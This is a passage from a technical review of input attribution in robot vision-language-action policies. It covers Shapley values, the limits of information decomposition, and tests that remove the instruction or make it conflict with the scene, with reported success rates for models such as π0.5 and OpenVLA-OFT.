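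Treating the two cameras as one input called vision restores the even split in both examples. But an image can itself be divided into patches, so there is no natural point at which to stop dividing inputs. Suppose an image has 99 patches, and either the image or the instruction alone is enough for the reach. If every patch is sufficient by itself, the instruction is one of 100 equivalent inputs, so it receives 1% of the credit. If the policy needs all 99 patches to recognise the scene, the instruction receives the credit in every order except those where it comes last, so its share is 99%. When the image counts as a single input, the instruction's share is 50% in either case.

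The percentage of credit given to language therefore means little without specifying which units are scored, such as individual image patches or whole modalities. Adding up patch scores is different from scoring vision as a whole. In a VLA, the images supply far more tokens than the instruction does, so this choice can decide which modality appears to dominate.

### Inputs that always occur together

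One way to represent a missing input is to replace it with a blank one. Many attribution methods instead average over other values the input could have taken, and researchers disagree about which values to use when inputs are correlated.

Let 1 now stand for the soup task and 0 for the milk task. Suppose the layout and the instruction always agree, and the tasks are equally frequent. A policy goes to the soup when its output is 1, and it reads only the layout, so $f(v,l) = v$. Its average output is ½, so when both inputs are 1, the credit to divide between them is 1 − ½ = ½.

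*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through this arrangement in two ways. Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing input according to what usually accompanies the known one, so the instruction "soup" implies the soup layout and an expected output of 1. The instruction raises the expected output by ½ if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so it receives the average, ¼, as does the layout. Interventional Shapley values draw the missing input without regard to the known one. Setting the instruction to "soup" then leaves the average output at ½ because the policy never reads the instruction, so the instruction receives 0 and the layout ½.

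Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version is right. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so measuring one input's effect means changing that input while leaving the distribution of the others alone. They object to the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators defined the values conditionally and used the interventional version as an approximation that was easier to compute, but Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation better than the definition.

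Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's most important features, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values, because those identify what the model uses. They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse model tends to rely on only one gene from a correlated group, but conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

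An interventional value describes how the policy's output changes, on average, when someone sets an input by hand, while a conditional value describes how much someone learns about the output by finding out what the input is. In the example, the instruction predicts where the arm will go but has no influence on it.

The difference is greater when several policies fit the same demonstrations. Each row below lists the image's credit and then the instruction's, with both inputs equal to 1 and the matched pairs as the background.

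| Policy | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the image | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Reads only the instruction | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| Either suffices | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Both needed | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

The conditional values are identical in all four rows because they depend only on what the policies do with matched inputs, where all four behave alike. The conditional interaction is also −½ in every row, because it reflects the redundancy in the data and would appear for any policy that reproduces the demonstrations. So a positive conditional score for language is not evidence that a policy uses its instruction. The interventional values identify the policies that use a single input, but the interventional interaction is needed to distinguish the last two rows. It is −½ for the either-suffices policy and +½ for the both-needed policy.

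Computing interventional values requires running the policy on input combinations that never occur in the data, such as the soup layout with the instruction to take the milk. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that such samples do not represent the underlying distribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers both this and the extra modelling of relations between inputs that conditional values require serious problems. However, only such mismatches can distinguish between policies trained on perfectly matched inputs, even if a policy's response to a mismatch is an accident of training.

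### Two sufficient causes

Philosophers of causation call a similar problem overdetermination. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. In a standard counterexample, which Mueller (2024) applies to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By Lewis's test, the breaking depends on neither throw, yet it is odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

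Under the either-suffices policy, removing only the image or only the instruction changes nothing, so someone who performs only those two tests will conclude that the policy uses neither. Agarwal (2025) makes the same inference in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, which proposes standards for explaining multimodal models, concluding that a model did not use the image if replacing it with a neutral reference leaves the output unchanged. That is correct for a policy that reads only the instruction, but wrong for the either-suffices policy, which would have reached given the image alone.

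Agarwal also requires an explanation to pass a necessity test for every modality, in which removing the highlighted parts of that modality must substantially change the output. No explanation of the either-suffices policy can pass, even an accurate one, because neither modality is necessary.

Mueller discusses components inside a network, such as neurons, but the recommended remedy also works for inputs. A researcher should activate a component when it is inactive, as well as disable it when it is active. For the toy policies, this means adding an input to a blank as well as removing it from the full set. Adding an input gives 1 for the either-suffices policy and 0 for the both-needed policy, and removing one gives the reverse. Removing both inputs together would also show that at least one of them matters. Inside a network, there are soon too many combinations to test, and an instruction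 that affects the movement through two routes may appear irrelevant when a researcher blocks only one.

It is unclear how often complete overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, researchers had not demonstrated it in large language models, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds something measurable. Suppose each input alone makes a reach 70% likely and the two together make it certain. Removing either one then lowers the probability by 30 percentage points. The test detects both inputs but understates their joint contribution, because the two losses add up to only 60 points out of 100.

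A variant of the bottle story is harder to deal with. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. Philosophers call this preemption, and the natural verdict is that Suzy's rock broke the bottle. A policy can work in the same way. It might follow the instruction whenever there is one and consult the scene only when the instruction is blank. Its formula is

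$$l + (1-l)\,v = v + l - vl$$

which is the formula of the either-suffices policy. The two policies give identical outputs for every input, so every method in the table gives them identical scores. Yet when both inputs are present, the instruction-first policy acts on the instruction and never consults the image. Whether language deserves half the credit or all of it depends here on the computation inside the policy.

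Mueller cites cases of preemption in language models, where one component takes over when another is disabled, and expects that removing one component at a time will identify the one that acts first. But removing that component changes the output only if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup fully restores the output, researchers also need to measure what happens between the component and the output to detect the original cause.

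### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input receives the credit it would have received from its own function alone.

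The theorem concerns predicting how the model's output would change if one input changed slightly. For any such method, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at distinguishing two possible local behaviours, such as a rising and a falling output.

For example, suppose a policy sets the arm's speed from one input, a distance reading $x$ scaled from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0. The speed could be $f(x) = x$ or $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness gives the reading a score of 1 under either formula. But at $x = 1$, a slightly smaller reading lowers the speed under the first formula and raises it under the second. The score measures the total change from the baseline, not the slope at $x = 1$. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by proving that altering a model only outside the neighbourhood of interest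 can give it any score without changing its local behaviour.

The result has several conditions:

- The input must be able to vary over an interval, or at least take more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the altered versions, as neural networks of reasonable size generally are.
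- The guarantee must hold for every model in the class.

The theorem doesn't cover the toy policies because their inputs take only the values 0 and 1, so their identical scores are a separate and simpler failure. Camera pixels and joint angles fit the first condition much better than the presence or absence of an instruction does. The theorem also doesn't rule out success on the models that training actually produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in single inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

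The experiments show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions. But none of the models was a robot policy, and the image experiments scored individual pixels, so the results don't establish that a score for a whole modality would perform as badly.

### Once the question is fixed

Defenders of attribution can reply that each method is well defined and that the disagreements arise because people ask different questions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) supports part of this reply. It shows that 26 existing methods all simulate removing inputs, but differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) similarly argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to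 asking which axioms someone prefers.

Bilodeau and colleagues also accept a version of this reply. They recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model as often as necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten inputs by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of sensitive models, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing every pixel this way is impractical.

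Whole modalities are few enough that a researcher can run the policy on every combination of them. Images, an instruction, action history and body state can each be intact or replaced, which makes 16 combinations. If the policy generates movements by flow matching, each run should use the same starting noise. The 16 outputs determine every removal score, Shapley value and interaction term for those four inputs and that choice of replacements. A division of credit only summarizes these outputs, and it loses information because different sets of outputs can give the same Shapley values, as the toy policies show.

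Even the full set depends on what replaces each input. A blank instruction and an instruction to take the milk both remove "soup", but they test different things. The either-suffices policy reaches for the soup when the instruction is blank. Its formula doesn't specify what happens when the layout indicates soup and the instruction is to take the milk, because 0 meant "blank", not "milk". Policies with this formula might differ in whether they follow the instruction or the scene. A blank input may also disrupt a policy just because it is unfamiliar, as may have happened to π0 on LIBERO-Object.

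The reply therefore works well for questions about a specified change. A developer can find out whether the arm would have gone to the milk if the user had asked for it by running the policy with that instruction. The reply works less well for asking what percentage of a reach was due to language. A developer can get a precise percentage by choosing Shapley values, a baseline and a list of inputs, but the policy's behaviour doesn't determine those choices. Even a complete record of the instruction-first policy's behaviour would not show that the image played no part in the decision.

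## Attribution and information scores computed on trained models

To divide credit among the inputs of their ALFRED policies, Jain and colleagues had to choose an attribution method, a layer of the network to apply it to, and a way of adding up the results. For the method, they chose gradient times input, which they applied to four policies. Two of them, MOCA and the Baseline that came with the ALFRED dataset, are recurrent networks, which process an episode step by step and carry a memory forward. The other two, ET (Episodic Transformer) and HiTUT, combine their inputs through attention.

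### Shares of credit in the ALFRED policies

The calculation takes place near the output, where the network brings the image, the instruction and the previous action together. Let $x$ be the numbers that represent the three inputs at that layer, and $p(a|x)$ the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. Each number receives the score

$$\alpha_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial \max_a p(a|x)}{\partial x_i}$$

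which estimates how much the probability of the preferred action depends on it. Jain and colleagues reduced each modality's scores to a single value, the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), and expressed the three values as percentages. They used 100 episodes for the trained policies. They also scored untrained copies with random weights, using five initialisations of each.

After training, vision received by far the largest share of attribution in ET. Attribution leaned slightly towards language in MOCA and was fairly even in Baseline and HiTUT, with somewhat more going to vision. Before training, most of the attribution in Baseline and MOCA went to the previous action. In ET, it went mostly to the previous action and the image, with very little to language, and in HiTUT it was already balanced.

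Jain and colleagues interpret the scores before training as a bias of the architecture, and the change during training as a bias from the data. They also observe that the policies with more even scores before training performed better after it. But there are only four policies, and they differ in many other ways. The starting shares also don't seem to last, since Baseline began with most of its attribution on the previous action and ended fairly balanced.

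The percentages depend heavily on the pooling rule, the formula that combines many scores into one. For example, 100 numbers might represent the instruction and 400 the image, each with a score of 0.1.

| Pooling rule | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of absolute scores (L1) | 20% | 80% |
| L2 norm | 33% | 67% |
| L1 divided by vector length | 50% | 50% |
| L2 divided by vector length | 67% | 33% |

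Jain and colleagues did not divide by vector length, because they wanted the number of features a designer gives a modality to count towards its share. But they acknowledge that a fair comparison between policies with different vector sizes would require scaling. ET's strong preference for vision and MOCA's slight preference for language may therefore partly reflect the sizes of their vectors.

Taking the L2 norm also discards the signs of the scores. If half of the instruction's numbers score +0.1 and the other half −0.1, the norm is the same as before, but the scores add up to zero. In a network whose remaining layers were linear, setting the instruction vector to zero would then leave the output unchanged. A modality can therefore have a large share by this measure even if removing it would have no effect. Jain and colleagues report no removal tests that would reveal such cases.

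The policy's confidence also affects the scores. The slope of an action's probability $p$ with respect to the network's raw output for that action is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Averaging the scores over an episode before converting them to percentages would therefore give far more weight to steps where the policy is unsure than to steps where it is confident. HiTUT, the best performer of the four, had low scores for all its inputs, possibly just because it was more confident.

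The "vision" numbers at this layer may also not represent only vision. Jain and colleagues list "dynamic filters" in MOCA's visual part. If the instruction sets those filters, the image features already depend on language, and some of language's influence counts as vision. The same problem arises in ET and HiTUT if the numbers are measured after even one layer of attention between modalities.

Jain and colleagues computed all the scores on episodes that the demonstrator completed, rather than the policies' own episodes, because most of the policies often failed and got stuck, for example facing a wall. In a demonstration, the previous action is always the demonstrator's and fits the image and the instruction. The scores therefore describe the policies only when their inputs agree, which is when redundant inputs are hardest to tell apart.

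Comparisons within one modality avoid some of these problems. Jain and colleagues also scored each word of the instruction and calculated the credit's average position in the instruction. ALFRED's instructions list steps in order, so the credit should move towards later words as the robot works through them. It did so almost linearly in MOCA, but Baseline and ET showed no such trend. Every word's vector has the same length, so vector length can't explain this difference. The trend is better evidence than the percentages are that MOCA's output responds to the relevant part of the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have acted differently with other words.

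The shares of the three modalities, by contrast, stayed fairly constant through the episodes and hardly differed between moving around and handling objects. Jain and colleagues had expected language to become more important later in an episode, and they suggest that the models may need improvement. A measure too insensitive to detect such changes could also produce this result.

### Blurring patches of the image

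Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measured how a VLA's actions change when parts of the camera images are missing. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each, then tested it on those tasks and on 23 new ones. The robot had a front, an overhead and a wrist camera.

They define their Interventional Significance Score as the change in the distribution of actions when the average token of the same modality replaces a single token. The algorithm they ran does something different. It blurs a random set of image patches, runs the policy, and records the squared difference between the new action $\hat a_k$ and the original action $a^*$. After $N$ runs, patch $i$ receives the score

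$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{i,k})\,\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

where $m_{i,k}$ is 0 if run $k$ blurs the patch and 1 if not, and $p$ is the probability of keeping a patch. With 100 runs, scoring one moment of an episode took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as choosing an action. The algorithm alters only the images, so it ranks image regions but gives no share to the instruction.

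Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the average change in the action when patch $i$ is blurred and the other patches are blurred at random. They also prove that, if the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the squared difference is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions. They acknowledge that the score can fail when a policy has several distinct movements to choose from. The runs of π0.5 also need to share the same starting noise.

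Neither proof covers redundant patches, but a simple case shows what happens to them. Suppose that a robot can locate a jar from either of two patches, one in the front view and one in the overhead view, and that its action changes by one unit only if both are blurred. Blurring one patch at a time gives each a score of 0. With random blurring, each scores $1-p$, the probability that the other is blurred as well. A patch that has no influence scores $(1-p)^2$, because some of the runs that blur it also happen to blur both useful patches. The useful patches therefore stand out by

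$$(1-p)-(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is 0.21 at $p = 0.3$, the setting that Zhang and colleagues used.

Random blurring can thus detect a redundant pair that the one-token definition would miss, but this advantage shrinks quickly as the number of interchangeable patches grows. With ten patches, the margin is $p(1-p)^9$, or about 0.012, and all ten are blurred together in only about three of 100 runs. The paper's algorithm defines $p$ as the probability of keeping a patch, but elsewhere the paper defines it as the probability of masking one. If 0.3 is the masking probability, the margin for ten patches falls to about 0.00001. An object that several cameras show in many patches could then score no higher than the wall behind it.

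The scores also can't reveal redundancy between modalities, because the instruction stays intact in every run. If either the groceries or the instruction alone would be enough for the policy, the groceries around the soup get low scores. Detecting their role would require runs that alter the image and the instruction together.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy uses the wrong parts of an image. They used exact outlines from the simulator to divide each view into three regions: the robot, the task-relevant objects and supports, and everything else. Their Nuisance Mass Ratio is the proportion of the highest-scoring patches in the third region. They argue that a good policy should have a ratio near zero because an expert's action depends only on the robot and the relevant objects.

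Over 41 tasks and five random seeds, with 25 trials for each combination, the correlation between this ratio and the success rate was −0.77, meaning the policy tended to succeed less often when more of the high scores fell on irrelevant regions. But this figure combines tasks that π0.5 had trained on, where it succeeded in 59% of trials, with new ones, where it succeeded in 24%. Unfamiliar tasks might both raise the ratio and lower the success rate, even if reliance on the background didn't cause the failures. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring" and adopted the top 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. The other cut-offs also gave negative correlations, but the correlation would probably be weaker than −0.77 on new tasks or with another policy.

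The ratio also doesn't account for how much of each image is irrelevant. In a jar-closing task, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and from 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera, depending on how the experimenters altered the images. The gripper and its target usually fill much of the wrist camera's view, so even randomly chosen patches would tend to give that camera a lower ratio.

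Someone also has to decide what is irrelevant. In a LIBERO-Object scene, the surrounding groceries would count as distractors, so a policy that used them to identify the task could rightly have a high ratio. In LIBERO-Spatial, though, an object that the robot never touches may be the landmark that identifies the right bowl, and treating it as irrelevant would penalise a policy for following the instruction.

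Zhang and colleagues compared their score with two that need less computation, attention weights and the length of each patch's vector. They altered irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and measured how strongly changes in each method's map of important patches correlated with changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length, depending on the alteration. This is a real advantage, but some of the agreement is built in because their score is itself an average of changes in the action.

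The attention weights came from the last layer of π0.5's image encoder, before the network combines the images with the instruction. They show how much image patches attend to one another, so they can't separate the contributions of vision and language. The comparison also doesn't test attention in the later layers, where image, language and action tokens interact.

### Information decomposition in models that answer questions

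*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) estimates redundant, unique and synergistic information in 26 vision-language models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. VLAs start from this type of network. The paper's estimator, BATCH, approximates the measure by Bertschinger and colleagues.

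Xiu and colleagues averaged the image tokens into one vector and the text tokens into another. They then ran each model on the full question, on the image with random noise in place of the text, and on the text with random noise in place of the image. The noise had the same mean and spread as the tokens it replaced. Each run gave a probability for every answer option. If the total was too low, they treated the model as having no preference. They then used BATCH to train a small network to find the joint distribution that the measure requires.

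Synergy was high on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in a picture. It was much lower on Reefknot, another test of whether models describe things that aren't there, and on PMC-VQA, which contains medical questions. Information unique to the text had a larger share on the latter two. Redundancy and information unique to the image were small on all four.

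The question format probably explains much of this. Someone who sees a cup in the image but hasn't read the question can't know whether the answer is "yes" or "no", or which letter stands for the right option. Someone who has read only the question can't know either, unless general knowledge is enough. This is like the colour case, with the question in place of the instruction. LIBERO-Object is more like the soup case, so the small redundancy in these benchmarks is not evidence that redundancy is small in robot policies.

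Xiu and colleagues also removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy. The rank correlation was strong on the two tasks with high synergy, MMBench (0.81) and POPE (0.74), but weaker on Reefknot (0.46) and PMC-VQA (0.40). The two measurements are closely related, though. A model has high synergy largely because it becomes uncertain when noise replaces the image, and such a model will usually also lose accuracy when the image is removed.

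In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with BATCH on 20 models and six benchmarks, adding MMStar and MMMU to the original four. They report broadly the same differences between tasks and the same relation to image removal. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on a particular selection of models, but repeating the analysis this way doesn't test the estimator independently.

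Their main experiments concern models that take video, audio and text. They keep the question $T$ fixed and decompose only what the video $V$ and the audio $A$ add about the answer $Y$:

$$I(Y;V,A\mid T) = U_V + U_A + R + S$$

Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and one version of VITA-1.5 were tested on questions about music videos. Even when a question required both sight and sound, most of the information was unique to either the video or the soundtrack, with more of it coming from the video. Shuffling the videos or the soundtracks between examples also indicated that the models relied more on vision. The same approach could separate the contributions of a robot's camera and its body state under a fixed instruction. It would not show whether the instruction and the scene are redundant, because it treats the instruction as given.

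### Different results for the same model

One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, appears in three of these studies, and two of them report very different profiles for it on questions from the same dataset, GQA. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated the decomposition after each of the model's 32 layers on six types of GQA question. At the last layer, information unique to language averaged about 82% of the total and information unique to vision about 6%, so language accounted for about 93% of the unique information. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, calculated the same type of share and got 58%.

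The methods differ in almost every step. Wu and colleagues' estimator, PID Flow, compresses the average image and question vectors, transforms them to approximately follow a normal distribution, and calculates the decomposition with the minimum rule. Amit and colleagues sort the model's internal vectors and outputs into clusters and solve for Bertschinger and colleagues' measure on the resulting table. Wu and colleagues also kept only questions the models answered correctly. Any of these differences could change the result, and no experiment has separated their effects.

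In Wu and colleagues' percentages, "language" means the positions in the network that hold the question. By the last layer, these positions also carry information from the image, so the result doesn't mean that the question alone determined 82% of the answer. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a translation of visual evidence into the language part of the network. Xiu and colleagues took their image and text vectors from the input, before this mixing, which may be one reason they found much more synergy on some tasks.

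Some of Wu and colleagues' numbers also conflict. Their abstract reports synergy below 2%, but their results for the six question types range from about 2.5 to 11%. Synergy was highest for questions about an object's category and next highest for questions about its attributes. The minimum rule always makes one of the two unique terms zero, yet several results have positive values for both. The totals reach 32 bits, and an answer would need more than four billion equally likely values to carry that much information. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute values and place more weight on the pattern across layers, which was similar in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

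To test their interpretation, Wu and colleagues blocked attention between the image and the question in all layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that vision's unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for only two of the six question types, spatial relations and logical selection. They offered a separate explanation for each group among the other four types. Because the experiment measured information after blocking a route inside the network, it doesn't show whether the profile predicts the loss of accuracy when the image is missing.

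Amit and colleagues applied their method to four models and five benchmarks. The share of the text was nearly always between 50 and 60%, with extremes of 49 and 65%. They define it as

$$C_T = \frac{U_T}{U_T+U_I}$$

where $U_T$ and $U_I$ are the information unique to the text and to the image. Redundancy and synergy don't enter the score. In their own check with artificial data, adding two independent inputs and multiplying them both gave about 50% each, although the two operations combine inputs in quite different ways. Amit and colleagues criticise MM-SHAP, a method that adds up absolute Shapley values for each modality, because it leaves out interactions. Their final percentage leaves them out too, even though their method calculates redundancy and synergy along the way. For SmolVLM, a small model, on science questions, those calculations gave 0.25 to 0.48 bits of synergy in different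 layers, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 bits unique to the text.

The share also responds weakly to changes in the input. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's average share fell only from 57.4 to 52.3%. When they added noise to the images, the image share rose from 42.6 to 44.9%. A measure of reliance on the question should not assign more than half of the total to filler text. These percentages describe how the internal vectors vary together, and they are poor predictors of what a model loses without an input.

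### From answer options to robot movements

None of these four studies estimates the decomposition for a robot policy. Their methods suit multiple-choice questions because the model gives a probability for each of a few options, and a researcher can average these probabilities over many questions to find out how common each answer is. Xiu and colleagues chose this format because BATCH needs a finite set of outputs.

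A VLA that produces continuous movements has no such list. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 produced chunks of 16 actions with eight numbers each, or 128 numbers per chunk. Even sorting each number only into high or low would allow $2^{128}$ different chunks, and almost none would occur twice. Flow matching also generates samples rather than directly supplying a probability for each possible chunk, so a researcher would need many samples for every observation.

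Mutual information is harder to use when a policy's movements vary continuously instead of falling into categories. If the policy produces one exact movement for each observation, the mutual information between observation and movement is infinite, because specifying an exact number takes unlimited bits. Adding random noise to the movement makes the information finite, but the result then depends on the amount of noise. Halving the noise adds at most about one bit for each independently varying number in the movement.

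Researchers could instead group similar movements into clusters, but the result would then depend on the clusters. An instruction that distinguishes between two adjacent cans will seem to carry no information about the action if reaches for both cans fall into the same cluster, but it may carry a full bit if each can has its own cluster. Xiu and colleagues avoided open-ended answers because they could not have separated the model's behaviour from the effect of the clustering.

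A more practical option is to reduce the movement to a discrete outcome, such as which of six objects the gripper closes on. The methods for multiple-choice questions could then apply, although the estimate would cover only the choice of object, not the path or the grip. Each observation would also require a complete attempt instead of a single run of the network.

The estimate would still depend on how the researcher measures the information each input provides on its own. If a policy always succeeds on LIBERO-Object, its recorded choices will show complete redundancy, whichever input it uses. Replacing the instruction with noise, as Xiu and colleagues do with text, could change the result. OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing on these tasks when its instruction is missing, so its choices would still seem predictable from the image. π0 usually fails without an instruction, so part of the same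 information could appear as synergy or as unique to language. The two profiles would differ only because of the runs with a missing input.

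## Tests that remove the instruction or make it contradict the scene

A researcher can also test a trained policy by changing its instruction and watching what the robot does. In a removal test, the researcher replaces the instruction with an empty or unreadable one and counts how often the robot still completes the task. In a conflict test, the instruction is readable but describes a task other than the one the scene suggests. Neither test requires an attribution formula or an estimate of information.

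### Success with an empty instruction

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports removal tests on five VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model. Each cell below gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with an empty one.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96% | 92 → 58% | – | 98 → 12% |
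| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6% | 91.0 → 55.0% | 86.4 → 56.6% | 92.6 → 5.8% |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60% | 98 → 48% | 87.6 → 28% | 94 → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70% | – | 83 → 67% | 97 → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0% | – | – | – |

They also tested a version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks in four levels of difficulty. Without an instruction, its success rate fell from 85% to 82% on the easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on the hard ones.

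Grant and colleagues conclude that language is necessary only when the scene doesn't determine the task. The Goal results support this, because every policy tested lost nearly all its success without an instruction. On Object, however, success without an instruction ranges from 0 to 96%, so here too policies respond very differently to the same redundancy.

These percentages also need to be compared with the success rate of guessing. An Object scene contains six possible targets, so a random pick would succeed about 17% of the time. On Goal, always performing the same task succeeds 10% of the time. On Spatial, the robot has to choose between two identical bowls, so guessing succeeds half the time. π0.5's 55% on Spatial is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while its 31.6% on Object is nearly twice the guessing rate.

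Xie and Alanwar ran OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks with unreadable instructions. Its overall success rate was similar, at 61 to 64%, but it consistently succeeded on some tasks and consistently failed on the others. The policy seems to prefer a particular bowl in each layout rather than guess afresh in each episode, and in about six of the ten layouts that bowl is the right one.

### Two ambiguities of removal

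OpenVLA-OFT's 96% on Object could mean that it never uses the instruction on these tasks, or that it falls back on the layout when the instruction is missing. With the toy policies, supplying the instruction alone helped to detect such a backup, but a real arm also needs the image to grasp anything. When Xie and Alanwar blurred OpenVLA-OFT's camera images on Goal but left the instruction intact, it completed the requested task 11% of the time, down from 97%. The policy may still have registered which task to do but been unable to aim the arm.

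A large drop is also ambiguous, because the policy may have needed the target's name or the unfamiliar blank may have disrupted it. Unfamiliar wording alone can have a large effect. Xie and Alanwar cite tests in which rewording the instruction without changing its meaning lowered the performance of seven configurations of five VLAs by 22 to 52 percentage points.

SmolVLA's result on Object looks like a disruption of this kind. If it had lost only the name of the target, it should sometimes have picked the right item by chance, but it failed in all 500 episodes. The empty prompt's short length is not the cause, because SmolVLA also completed 0 of 50 episodes when Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with function words of the same token count, compared with 46 of 50 with the true instruction. This filler was also unfamiliar, though, so the test can't separate the effect of the missing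 name from that of the strange wording. With the same filler, π0.5 completed 12 of 150 episodes on Goal, but this is weak evidence of disruption because a policy needs the instruction on Goal and should fail with any filler.

A readable instruction that names the wrong object is a better comparison. If a policy fails only because it lacks the target's name, a wrong name should lower its success rate at least as much as an empty instruction does. This held for GR00T N1.5 on Object, which completed the original task in 50% of episodes with a wrong name and 70% with an empty instruction. X-VLA completed it in 60 to 90% of episodes with wrong names and 60% with an empty instruction, so part of its loss with the empty instruction probably comes from the blank input itself rather than from the missing name.

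Recording what the robot does when it fails also helps. With an unreadable instruction on Goal, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carried out a default task, which for OpenVLA-OFT was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials and found that, without an instruction, most grasps were still around the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. These movements were purposeful, so losing the instruction had not simply broken the policies' control of the arm.

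A policy that clearly relies on its instruction may still not use the instruction's meaning. π0.5 evidently relies on the words that name the task, but when Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of them, it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction.

### Weighing two sources that disagree

In a conflict test, the familiar layout might point to the soup while the instruction asks for the milk. Psychologists have long used such conflicts to study how people combine their senses. The standard account, reliability weighting, says that people average two estimates and give more weight to the more precise one. For an estimate $s_V$ from vision and $s_T$ from touch, with error variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$, the combined estimate is

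$$\hat{s} = w_V s_V + (1-w_V)\,s_T, \qquad w_V = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2}$$

Suppose a block looks 55 mm tall, with a typical error of 1 mm, and feels 50 mm tall, with a typical error of 2 mm. If each sense is weighted by the inverse of its squared error, vision's weight is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 54 mm. If blur raises the visual error to 4 mm, vision's weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate to 51 mm. Ernst and Banks (2002) found that people combine vision and touch in this way, and that touch dominated when the experimenters added visual noise.

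Under this rule, each sense keeps its weight even if the other usually provides the same information. People use both vision and touch to judge the height of a block, for example, although the two normally agree. Xie and Alanwar therefore asked whether models also weight their inputs by reliability or drop an input that was redundant in training.

Xie and Alanwar first tested six vision-language models on a task with a numerical answer. Each model received a sentence about the position of a red marker and an image of the marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. Xie and Alanwar made the image less reliable by blurring the marker and adding noise, and the sentence less reliable by replacing the exact position with an interval covering up to half the line. Each source had six levels of reliability. They calculated the ideal weights from the models' errors with each source alone. They then made the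 two sources disagree by 0.05 or 0.10 and used the answers to calculate how much weight the models gave the image.

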